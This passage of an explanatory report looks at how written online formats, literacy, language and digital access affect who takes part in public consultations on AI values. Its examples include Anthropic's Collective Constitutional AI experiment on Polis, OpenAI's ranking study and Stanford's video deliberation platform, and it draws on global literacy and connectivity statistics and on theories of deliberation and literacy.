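# Written online formats, literacy and digital access in AI deliberation platforms

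## What do AI deliberation platforms ask participants to do?

AI deliberation platforms are online tools that gather the public's views on artificial intelligence, or that use AI to run, translate or summarise a public discussion. Companies and researchers who build AI systems use them for value elicitation, which means collecting people's views on how an AI system should behave so that those views can guide its design or training. Most of these platforms use written text. Participants read short statements or sample answers on a screen, click to react, and sometimes type something of their own. People who read slowly, type with difficulty, lack a suitable device or feel unsure about putting an opinion in writing may take part less, or not at all. Whether this changes the values developers collect depends first on what the tasks involve.

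### Why developers ask the public

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to answer in ways people prefer, and someone has to decide whose preferences count. In 2023, employees were making that decision at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Under a method named Constitutional AI, they wrote a list of principles (the "constitution") and trained the model to follow it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says the company turned to the public because writing the principles down, which made the model's values easier to inspect, also exposed how much say the company had over them. Anthropic consulted the public in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs public consultations on AI. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives a different reason,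 that generative AI will shape how large numbers of people work and communicate.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the full research paper on the experiment, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) also argue from fairness. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. They suggest that their method is a step towards such a procedure because "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote". Participants did all have the same buttons and text box, but they may not have been equally able to use them. The team, citing privacy, did not break its results down by demographic group.

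### The choices behind a format

Deliberation here means discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against options before they judge. *Online Deliberation Design* (Davies and Chandler, 2011) classifies the choices that organisers face. Three of these determine most of what participants must be able to do: whether they meet in one room or join from separate places, whether they take part at the same time (synchronously) or at different times (asynchronously, as on a forum), and whether they communicate in speech, text, images or a mixture.

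Whether participants write or speak doesn't determine whether they take part live. They can type in a live text chat, for example, or leave a voicemail for others to hear later. They can also receive information in one format and respond in another, such as by listening to the arguments and typing a reply, or reading them and answering aloud. Some organisers combine formats. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in Taiwan in which 104 people voted online on written statements and 44 people came to a workshop in Taipei a few days later.

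### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults for Anthropic's experiment. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently both read and talked about generative AI. Participants opened a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", which had a few paragraphs of explanation and a list of frequently asked questions.

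A modified version of Polis, an open-source tool that governments and campaign groups use to map public opinion, sat below the explanation. Its makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, present it in *Polis* (2021) as a way to scale deliberation beyond small groups in a room. In practice, participants see one short statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can write a separate one, which standard Polis limits to 140 characters. This is barely deliberation by the definition above, and Huang and colleagues list discussion between participants among the improvements they would make.

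The software picks the next card. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, worked out how from the source code, as part of a study of 119 Polis conversations. From 2018 to early 2025, a period that covers Anthropic's experiment, Polis drew statements at random with a weight equal to the square of this product:

(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × N

Here p is roughly the share of voters who passed on the statement, and a is roughly the share who agreed. E measures how far the statement separates voters from one another, and N is a novelty bonus that starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as votes come in. Unclear writing lowers a statement's weight under this rule. For example, two statements might have the same E and ten votes each. If all ten voters agreed with the first, while five agreed with the second and five passed, Polis gives the first about eleven times the weight. People pass for many reasons,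 surely including that they cannot understand the statement.

Anthropic and its partner supplied 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them had been confused and had written off-topic entries. Some seeds were plain ("The AI should not say racist or sexist things"). Another was harder to take in from a card, as it would require the AI to correct "historical injustices and systemic biases" through the way its algorithms make decisions.

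Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. (Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, though their totals work out at 38.) Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project then cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant entries, and statements too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they repaired the wording instead, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They removed about three quarters of the statements, whereas organisers rejected about 45% across the Polis conversations that Gelauff could classify. Huang and colleagues don't break down the removals by reason, so readers can't tell how many statements were duplicates and how many would have been accepted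 if a more practised writer had phrased them.

Next came the grouping of voters. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, most of it blank. Polis compresses the table with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which voters differ most, and places each person as a point on a two-dimensional map. A second procedure, k-means clustering, sorts nearby points into groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. (The sum exceeds 1,002 because the team had yet to remove invalid participants.)

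The team multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that agreed, to find statements with support in both. They call the result group-aware consensus. The votes below are an invented example for a population of 100.

| Statement | Group A (70 people) | Group B (30 people) | Everyone | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit its mistakes | 63 agree (90%) | 27 agree (90%) | 90% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | Yes |
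| The AI should stay out of politics | 70 agree (100%) | 12 agree (40%) | 82% | 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40 | No |
| The AI should keep its answers short | 56 agree (80%) | 24 agree (80%) | 80% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | No |

The statement about politics has slightly more support overall than the one about short answers, but it scores far lower because most of group B does not agree with it. The real cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

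*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process remains a kind of rule by the majority. The multiplication softens this for a minority that votes as a bloc, since 30 people can block a statement that 70 people like, but it gives them no way to get their own principle adopted. It does little for people whose votes are scattered across both groups, and nothing for people who never voted. A pass lowers the score just as a disagreement does, so a reader who passes because the wording is too hard counts against the idea.

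The team chose the cut-off of 0.723 to get 95 public statements, matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They took the highest-scoring statements, merged those that overlapped, and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final list had 75 principles. Because of the merging, an idea that ten people typed separately carried no more weight than an idea that one person typed, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether this was the right trade-off.

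In training, a grader model compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the new model learned from those choices. The team trained a second model in the same way, but on Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues report that the two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3% for the public version, 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a stereotyping test. The team had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles, which limits what anyone can conclude. Still, a different list of principles produced a somewhat different model, so it matters whose statements and votes went into the list.

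### What each step takes

| Step | What the participant does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Answers an online invitation and two screening questions | A device, a connection, English, some earlier contact with news about AI |
| Starting | Reads the instructions | Reading, and enough confidence to judge rules for a new technology |
| Voting | Reads statements one at a time and clicks | Reading, a few minutes of attention |
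| Writing | Types a rule that makes sense on its own | Typing, composing a clear sentence, extra time, belief that the idea deserves other people's attention |
| Moderation, grouping and selection | Nothing further | Earlier wording that moderators and other voters can understand |

Voting is the easiest of the text-based tasks. The instructions told people they could finish after 40 votes, which is at most about 900 words of reading at 140 characters a card. The cards are separate, so someone who misunderstands one can still follow the next. People can vote without writing anything. Writing a statement requires all the reading that voting does, and a good deal more.

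A small share of participants writes the statements that everyone else votes on. Across Gelauff's conversations, which had about 113,000 participants, only 15.8% ever submitted a statement, and the median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes. Limited literacy doesn't explain all of this, since many people presumably found their view already on a card or had no more time.

### Three points of loss

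A platform can lose people when they try to join, when they try to contribute, and when organisers work out the result. Researchers in this field have long distinguished joining from contributing. Davies and Chandler separate "external inclusiveness", or how closely the participants match the target population, from "internal inclusiveness", such as how often members of a minority contribute once they have joined.

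Being counted in the result needs separate treatment, because a person can join and do the task without affecting the result. Polis normally leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of the grouping, unless they have voted on every available statement. Moderators can also reject a statement for its phrasing. Gelauff notes that Polis doesn't tell participants whether moderators accepted their statements, so someone whose wording was rejected has no prompt to try again. The remedies also differ, since lending someone a phone helps them join but doesn't help them write a statement that passes moderation.

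### Ranking answers and talking on video

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried a different written task. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 prompts, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four chatbot answers from best to worst. They then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own.

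Participants have much more to read than in Polis, with up to 80 full answers and 120 criteria compared with about 40 single sentences. But the material is concrete, and many people will find it easier to say which of four replies they prefer than to judge a general rule about fairness.

Writing is optional here too, and written criteria carry less weight than ready-made ones. OpenAI did not show a person's written criteria to anyone else, so each had only one rater, and in the fuller version of the dataset a criterion's weight grows with the fourth root of its number of raters. A ready-made criterion with sixteen raters therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating. Language-model classifiers also removed written criteria that were unclear or off-topic, but the team kept many with spelling and grammar mistakes if their meaning was clear, which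 disadvantages weak writers less than requiring polished sentences would.

In live video discussion, participants mostly talk instead of typing. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which puts 8 to 15 people in a video room with no human moderator. Participants click to join a visible queue and get 45 seconds to speak by default. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes receives an on-screen nudge. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, including 1,602 in four countries who discussed generative AI in October 2023. Participants hear one another's reasons and can answer them, which Polis and OpenAI's task do not allow.

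Video deliberation changes the demands on participants more than it reduces them. People have to join at a set time with a working microphone and a steady connection, and be willing to speak in front of strangers. Gelauff and colleagues warn that the technology is a barrier for people with limited technical skills or with impairments that the interface is poorly designed for, and that some people have no quiet space at home. Participants also still have to read, because recorded audio introduces each topic but the arguments for and against it appear in writing beside the video, as do the nudges. In many sessions, participants spend the last 15 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts, which they have to type.

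## Who is shut out before the discussion starts?

To join a written platform, a person needs a device, an internet connection and the ability to read the language on the screen. International agencies estimate how many people lack each of these, but for different years and age groups, so their figures give the problem's rough size but not a single total.

### The official figures

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Relatively few countries survey households about internet use, mainly because of the cost. ITU's statisticians fill the gaps with models that use subscription numbers, prices, national income and other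 data, as ITU (2025) explained for the previous edition. They have since lowered their estimate of the number offline in 2025 from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion, so small changes from year to year deserve some caution.

In 2024, the latest year with a figure, 739 million people aged 15 and over could not read and write. Two thirds of them were women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used the same total in September 2026. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) defines literate people as those who can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple sentence about their everyday life. Census takers and interviewers typically ask people whether they can do this, or ask one household member about the others, rather than testing them. The answer is yes or no, although the UN's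 *Youth/adult literacy rate* points out that skill lies on a continuum. Someone who can write "I have two sons" counts as literate but may be unable to follow a statement about systemic biases.

For richer countries there is a real test. In 2022 and 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, assessed about 160,000 adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, according to Schleicher and Scarpetta (2024), in *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations*. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists if the information is clearly marked. Those below it can manage short, simple sentences at best. (A newer OECD figure of 31% also counts people who are weak only with numbers, so it is not a reading figure.)

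*Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) reports that the share of adults with very weak reading has risen from 18% to 28% in just over a decade in the United States, where Anthropic recruited for its 2023 experiment. Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager call this group functionally illiterate, a term that includes people who can read but struggle with routine written tasks, such as processing information on a form or following the directions on a prescription.

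Women in low- and middle-income countries were 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2025, according to *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) by GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* gives the underlying rates as 74% of men and 65% of women, a gap of nine percentage points, or 12% of the men's rate. In total, 810 million women and 595 million men in these countries do not use mobile internet. The relative gap is 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 25% in South Asia, but only 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026).

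| Measure | Figure | Year | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People offline | 2 billion | 2026 | All ages, worldwide | Household surveys where they exist, models elsewhere |
| People who cannot read and write a simple sentence | 739 million | 2024 | Aged 15 and over, worldwide | Mostly people's own reports, with a model for regional averages |
| Adults with low reading skill | 26% | 2022–23 | Aged 16 to 65, average of the OECD countries that took part | A test |
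| Gender gap in mobile internet use | 12% | 2025 | Aged 18 and over, low- and middle-income countries | More than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 countries, plus models |

### Why the figures cannot be added

The first two rows add up to 2.7 billion people, but that total counts twice anyone who is both offline and unable to read. If everyone who cannot read were also offline, the number of people with either problem would be 2 billion. The true number is between the two, and the overlap is probably large, since GSMA lists literacy and digital skills among the top reasons people give for not using mobile internet.

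Most of the 810 million women are already included in ITU's 2 billion. The overlap isn't complete because a woman who goes online only on a computer at work is in ITU's count of internet users but not in GSMA's count of mobile users. ITU's total also includes small children, whom developers wouldn't consult anyway. The figure is least certain for children under five because household surveys rarely cover them.

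In rich countries, by contrast, most weak readers must be online. Schleicher and Scarpetta report that 93% of adults in OECD countries used the internet in 2023. Even if the 7% who were offline all had low reading skill, another 19% of adults would have low reading skill and be online. Counting only people without internet access therefore misses most of the problem in the countries where AI developers recruit most of their participants. Weak readers who are online can open the web page, but they may struggle with the paragraph of instructions at the top.

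How much they struggle depends on the task. People at Level 1, and perhaps below, can understand a plain Polis statement, such as the one about racist or sexist remarks. OpenAI's ranking task is much harder.

### Layers of access

The digital divide means unequal access to devices and connections, and unequal skill in using them. Lack of network coverage now explains little of it. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network and 24% are offline, so at least 21% of the world's population has coverage but does not use the internet.

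Devices and their cost explain more. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries, and not every phone can open a web page. People tell GSMA that affordability, mainly of handsets, is one of the top barriers. Data is also expensive in the least developed countries, where the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide and the usual affordability target of 2%.

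Written platforms have an advantage over video for people with little data or an unreliable connection. The average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes a month. Forty short statements use almost none of that, whereas a long video discussion could use a good part of it. A text page also works better on a connection that drops.

Many people who have a phone and a data plan lack the skill to do much with them. In the eight countries that reported overall skill levels for ITU's *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025), the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%. ITU infers skill from what people say they have done online in the last three months, so it can underrate people who have a skill but had no reason to use it. Still, someone who sends voice messages to relatives every day may never have created an account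 or filled in an online form, and most AI consultations start with one of these.

Language is a separate barrier from literacy. In the latest round of the OECD's survey of adult skills, people who could not answer the opening questionnaire in any language on offer received a "doorstep interview", a short tablet questionnaire available in 43 languages. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 91% of those who completed one had come from another country and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school. Many of them presumably read well in another language and would need only a translation, not a reading class.

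The evidence on disability is thinner. ITU breaks down its headline figures by income, gender, age and location, but not by disability. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) names women with a disability among the most underserved, alongside women who have low literacy, have low incomes or live in rural areas. A written format is hard for many people with dyslexia, and for blind people if the page does not work with a screen reader, but it may be the easiest way to take part for people who are deaf or cannot speak. Anthropic interviewed a Ukrainian office worker who is mute and had built a text-to-speech tool with Claude to talk with friends almost in real time.

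Other people could take part but don't want to, and so are not being excluded. OECD data give little support to the idea, convenient for developers, that most weak readers are in this group. Among adults with low literacy or numeracy, 16% believe strongly that they can influence politics, against 18% of adults with medium skills. The low-skilled group is less likely to believe this in 11 countries and more likely in Israel and Poland. Believing that one can influence politics is different from wanting to spend an evening on rules for a chatbot, but the gap is small. The low-skilled adults do report less trust in other people, and it takes some trust to give opinions and personal details to an unfamiliar website.

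### What AI projects have required

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide. OpenAI attributed this to a lack of reach or availability on most of the platforms it had consulted. It warned that the divide can skew results, since some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

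This account comes from the organisers and includes no numbers. It still deserves some weight because the teams used various methods and had good reason to want a broad sample. OpenAI suggested that reaching people across digital and cultural divides might take more investment in outreach and better tools.

Two of the teams tried other approaches. Ubuntu-AI built a platform that pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their own designs and backgrounds. Payment gives people a reason to join, but they still have to get online. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held focus groups in person as well as online, though speech recognition tools worked poorly with the participants' languages.

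OpenAI's next large exercise, the 2025 ranking study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, was open only to people who could read English. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. They could explain their choices in their native language, which helps because many people read a second language better than they write it. But each participant reviewed at least five prompts with four answers each, which meant reading and comparing at least 20 answers in English.

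The English requirement excludes a minority of people in the United States, including many recent migrants, but most adults in Mexico or Japan. The Mexicans and Japanese who remain have probably had more schooling, or more contact with foreigners, than their neighbours. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirement, along with other criteria, introduced selection bias, and that the pool was small relative to the world's population. It still used the results to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

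Anthropic removed the language barrier in its largest exercise. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, which asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Participants included a Chilean who had run a butcher's shop for more than 20 years and had used a computer two or three times before starting a business with AI.

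Participants needed an account to take part. Around 23,000 came from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe, nearly half the total. About 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa and about 5,000 from South Asia, together roughly 9%. More than two thirds of the women without mobile internet live in those last two regions.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the limits of its interviews. It says the participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that people with Claude accounts are probably early adopters who are keener than most on new technology. It adds that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have led people to dwell on the positive. Interviewing Claude's users is the right way to learn what they want, but Anthropic draws a wider conclusion. It says the interviews give a sense of "what people want from AI broadly", and that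 this informs how it builds Claude.

The number of interviews does not support that wider claim, because Anthropic interviewed only account holders. Interviewing another 80,000 of them would show more precisely what they think, but would add nothing about people without accounts.

### How modest losses multiply

A person usually has to meet several of these conditions in turn. Suppose a country has 20,000 adults, of whom half finished secondary school and half left early. A developer recruits through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. The numbers below are invented, and each percentage is a share of the people who passed the previous step.

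| Step | Finished school | Left early |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Connected to the internet | 9,000 (90%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Reads the study's language | 8,100 (90%) | 4,900 (70%) |
| Belongs to the recruitment panel | 810 (10%) | 343 (7%) |
| Finishes the task | 729 (90%) | 240 (70%) |

At every step, early leavers get through at 70% to 78% of the rate for everyone else. No single gap looks alarming, but together they make early leavers only a third as likely as everyone else to be in the results. As a result, early leavers are half the country but a quarter of the sample.

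The panel step excludes by far the most people, at least nine in ten from each group. It skews the sample only slightly more than the other steps do, because skew depends on how differently a step affects the two groups. If 10% of each group had belonged to the panel, that step would have left the mix unchanged. An organiser who looks only for the step with the most dropouts may therefore fix the wrong step.

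Published national averages are not enough to fill in such a table, for the same reason that the official figures cannot be added. If 70% of a country's adults are connected and 70% read the study's language, the share who do both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 49% only if the two were independent, and they are surely related. An organiser has to measure the losses in order, on the same people.

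The usual fix is a quota, a fixed number of places for each country, age group or gender. Suppose the developer in the example wants 200 women and 200 men, and that women and men pass each step at the same rates. Everyone who fills a place has still passed all four steps, so about 150 people in each group finished school and 50 left early. The sample matches the country on gender, but three quarters of it still comes from the half of the population that finished school. A quota by age or country works the same way. If OpenAI had reserved 100 places for Mexico, for example, they would have gone to 100 Mexicans who read English.

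A quota by schooling would do better. The developer could take 200 people from each group, since 240 early leavers finished the task. Weighting, which counts each early leaver's answers more heavily, has a similar effect. But all of those early leavers are online and read the study's language, and they are used to represent the 5,100 who are offline or don't read it. This matters only if the two kinds of early leaver want different things from AI, but the developer can't check that from the sample, because it could not have included anyone from the second kind.

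To bring those people in, an organiser has to change the conditions of entry, as the OECD had to do to count low skills properly. Its first round of testing, a decade earlier, dropped people who could not complete the opening questionnaire because of language, and so understated how many adults had very low skills in countries with many recent migrants. The doorstep interview put them back into the totals, though only with scores that statisticians estimated from their backgrounds. Sweden's interviewers used interpreters systematically, so everyone could answer the full opening questionnaire and the country needed no doorstep interviews.

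## Does a written format favour one way of reasoning?

People who reach the task may still find that it suits some ways of making a point better than others. Political theorists made this complaint about spoken debate in the 1990s, in response to deliberative democrats, who think a decision is legitimate when citizens reach it by giving one another reasons and not just by counting votes. Polis and similar platforms involve a lot of voting and almost no exchange of reasons, so only part of the complaint applies to them, but that part applies even more than it does to a debate.

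### Sanders and Young on who sounds reasonable

The American political scientist Lynn Sanders drew on studies of juries in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argued that some citizens are better than others at putting a view in terms that listeners recognise as rational, and that theorists who equate democracy with deliberation then treat these people as the good democrats. She added that asking for calm talk about a shared problem shuts out talk that is "impassioned, extreme, and the product of particular interests" (quoted by the civic studies scholar Peter Levine). Her hardest argument to answer is that prejudiced listeners give less weight to certain people, however good their reasons. Nobody can rebut this prejudice, because it isn't voiced as an argument, and neither better rules nor more education for the speakers will change it.

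Sanders proposed testimony instead. People would describe the world as they see it, in their own way, without having to stay calm or appeal to a common interest. A view would deserve attention because everyone should have a chance to tell their story, not because it had won an argument.

Juries may be weaker evidence for Sanders's argument than Sanders thought. Poama (2020) reviewed the experiments in *Waiving jury deliberation* and found mixed results. In one, 59% of individual jurors remembered the testimony accurately, while juries that had discussed it had an accuracy rate of 93%. In another, discussion improved recall of the central facts by only 1%. Discussion reduced the stereotypes that jurors brought to court but strengthened those triggered by the trial. These results are too mixed to support a general conclusion about deliberation. Most of the experiments tested how well juries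 handle evidence, however, and a jury could remember all the evidence and still not give some jurors a hearing, which was Sanders's complaint.

Levine takes her worries seriously, and he and a colleague found that many activists from the Global South shared them. But he objects that refusing to give reasons is also a privilege. Autocrats can say "because I said so", and people protesting against them have long demanded reasons.

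The philosopher Iris Marion Young gives a fuller account of style in *La democracia y “el otro”* (Young, 1997), the Spanish version of an essay on the limits of deliberative democracy. She traces the norms of debate to courts, parliaments and scientific argument, which for most of their history admitted few people. These norms favour asserting over exploring, general principles set out in order from premise to conclusion, and a calm, literal manner over emotion and metaphor. She argues that educated white middle-class people, especially men, are more likely to speak this way and to feel entitled to, while others say less or apologise for rambling. Her generalisations about how whole groups talk are sweeping, but her argument depends only on styles differing and on some people getting much more practice in the favoured one.

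Young later called the result internal exclusion, in which people are in the room but their words count for less because of how they say them. Wu's article *論審議的多元溝通模式* (吳, 2022), on the forms of communication that deliberation should admit, describes residents of a sanatorium in Taiwan who could speak at official meetings. Officials took little notice because the residents didn't argue in an orderly form.

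Young wanted three other kinds of communication alongside argument:

- Greeting means recognising the people one is talking to before trying to persuade them. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, admits to wondering at first what greeting had to do with the serious business of democracy, and came to agree that reasons have little effect between people who haven't acknowledged each other.
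- Rhetoric means fitting words to a particular audience. Young thought this often showed more attention to listeners' needs than neutral-sounding speech, which can itself disguise self-interest.
- Storytelling lets people explain a situation that others have never been in. Her example was a university where students who use wheelchairs ask for resources. Describing an ordinary day on campus may be the only way to make others see what the problem is.

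### What happens to these arguments on a Polis card

Polis statements are short and unsigned, which changes the argument a good deal.

| Objection to deliberation | Does it apply to an unsigned card? |
|---|---|
| Listeners discount certain people whatever they say | Mostly not, though spelling and vocabulary still give clues |
| Confident people take up the time | Partly. Nobody can interrupt, but people still judge whether their own idea is worth typing |
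| Arguments must run in order from premise to conclusion | No. A card needs no argument |
| Assertion beats tentative speech | Yes, more than in a room. Nobody can agree with a question |
| General claims beat particular ones | Yes, more than in a room |
| Calm, literal speech beats passion and metaphor | Partly. Tone and gesture disappear, but an unusual figure of speech may draw passes |
| Talk must serve a shared aim | Yes. A statement needs support in both groups of voters |

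Unsigned cards most weaken the hardest step in Sanders's argument. Lupia and Norton, writing about power and language in deliberation, argue that people in a discussion find it difficult or impossible to "unsee" one another's bodies and the status those bodies suggest. People reading unsigned cards don't see the writers, so a cleaner's statement and a professor's look alike if both use plain words and correct spelling.

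Young's point about the inner sense of being entitled to speak still applies, because that sense affects people before anyone else is involved. A lack of it may be one reason why so few Polis participants write a statement.

Stories do worst. In an invented example, someone types, "A computer turned down my mother's loan and nobody at the bank could tell her why." At 82 characters it fits easily on a card, but voters can't sensibly agree or disagree with it. Many will pass, so Polis will show it to fewer people. The writer would do better with a rule, such as "AI should give reasons when it refuses someone a loan", which might win support from nearly everybody.

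The rule leaves out part of the story. The mother's real trouble may have been that no employee had the power to overrule the computer, in which case an explanation would not have helped her. Someone who heard the story could ask about that and suggest a right of appeal, but voters who see only the rule can't, and neither can the company that trains a model on it.

Levine's defence of reasons applies to AI developers here. A card spares people from having to argue well, which helps those with little practice. But it also lets a developer adopt a statement without knowing why people agreed with it, or reject one without explaining why.

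Other written formats differ in what they require. OpenAI's ranking task doesn't require participants to state a general principle, and Anthropic's interviews let people tell a story, although they told it to Claude and not to one another.

### Does writing change thought itself?

Sanders and Young wrote about ways of speaking, which people can learn and listeners can learn to accept. A more radical view is that writing produces a kind of thinking that people without writing lack. If that were true, reading the cards aloud to people who cannot read would not be enough, because they would struggle with abstract rules in any format.

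The American literary scholar Walter Ong gave the best-known version in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). People without writing can keep only what they can remember, he argued, so they think in formulas, repetition and stories about concrete situations. Writing frees them from that work and lets them analyse ideas apart from the person who holds them. The British anthropologist Jack Goody proposed a more specific mechanism in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977). Writing puts words in front of the eye, in lists and tables, so readers can set statements side by side and notice contradictions. (Polis, which shows one card at a time, gives readers little chance to do this.)

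Ong relied heavily on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with villagers in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. One man answered that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. Ong took such answers as a sign that people without writing don't reason from premises alone, but the answers could equally show a sensible refusal to vouch for something on a stranger's word.

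Later experiments seemed to support Ong's side. In Senegal in the 1960s, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures and objects into groups and explain their choices. Children at school switched more easily between sorting by colour, shape and use, and gave fuller explanations. Greenfield connected this to written language, which has to make sense away from the situation it describes. But *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) pointed out that none of this research had tested literacy separately from schooling. The children who could read had also spent years in classrooms, where adults constantly ask pupils to sort things and justify their answers.

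### The Vai study

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, two American psychologists, were able to study reading separately from schooling among the Vai of north-west Liberia. About 150 years earlier, the Vai had invented a script for their language in which each character stands for a syllable. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could use it. They learned it from friends and relatives, without schools or professional teachers, and used it mainly for letters and records. Other Vai could read some Arabic, mostly to read the Qur'an, and about 6% had learned English at school, according to LCHC's *Chapter 3*, a history by Cole's laboratory of its own research.

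Scribner and Cole did their fieldwork from 1973 to 1978. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018) notes that they had Luria's expedition in mind when they planned it. They first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those on which other psychologists had built their theories. They then tested the claim, taken from Goody, that literacy teaches people to analyse language. When neither approach showed much, they watched what Vai people did with the script and designed tasks that called for the same skills.

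| Task | Result for people literate in the Vai script |
|---|---|
| Sorting, verbal reasoning and other general tests | No significant advantage over people who could not read. Schooling did help |
| Defining words, drawing conclusions from a syllogism, telling a name from the thing it names | No consistent advantage |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | A small advantage |
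| Explaining a board game to someone who has never seen it | Far better, both face to face and in a dictated letter |
| Understanding recorded sentences spoken one syllable at a time | Advanced readers did best of all groups |
| Understanding the same kind of recording, spoken one word at a time | No advantage |
| Combining pictures by their sounds to make a new word | Very good. People who could not read managed about half |

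The advantages match what Vai readers practise. The script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers say strings of syllables aloud, trying different tones, until they recognise the words. The syllable task uses almost exactly the same skill. People who wrote letters in Vai, which have to make sense to a reader in another village, also explained the game better. On every task, some people who could not read scored highly.

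Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy among the Vai brought particular skills but no general power of abstraction. In a companion paper, they wrote of the "frailty" of the evidence that certain kinds of thinking depend on writing. Their results count strongly against the idea that people must be able to read to weigh a general rule. The results have little bearing on Goody's historical argument, since a society may change over centuries of keeping lists and archives even if learning to read does little for one person's reasoning.

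There are two reasons for caution. Vai men chose whether to learn the script, so those who did may already have been better at explaining things. The Vai also used writing for only a few purposes. Scribner and Cole expected people who use it for many purposes, as office workers in rich countries do, to develop skills that carry over more widely.

The board game result still matters most for AI platforms, because a Polis statement has to make sense to a stranger who cannot ask what it means, and practice at writing letters seems to teach people to write that way. The text box therefore favours people who are skilled at explaining, but people without that skill may have equally good judgement about how an AI system should behave.

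To write for Polis, even practised Vai letter writers would have to give up their own idea of a good letter. One farmer told the researchers that a writer must first make the reader understand that he is being informed. A letter from 1964 opens by naming the recipient, greeting him and his wife or mother, announcing that information follows and saying that the writer wants a favour. In English translation, this opening takes about 150 characters, which would exceed the limit for a Polis card before the writer had said what the favour was.

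### Meetings that rely on being there

Many societies make collective decisions by talking, and scholars have described in detail the rules some of them follow. Three examples show how much of the process involves more than the words spoken.

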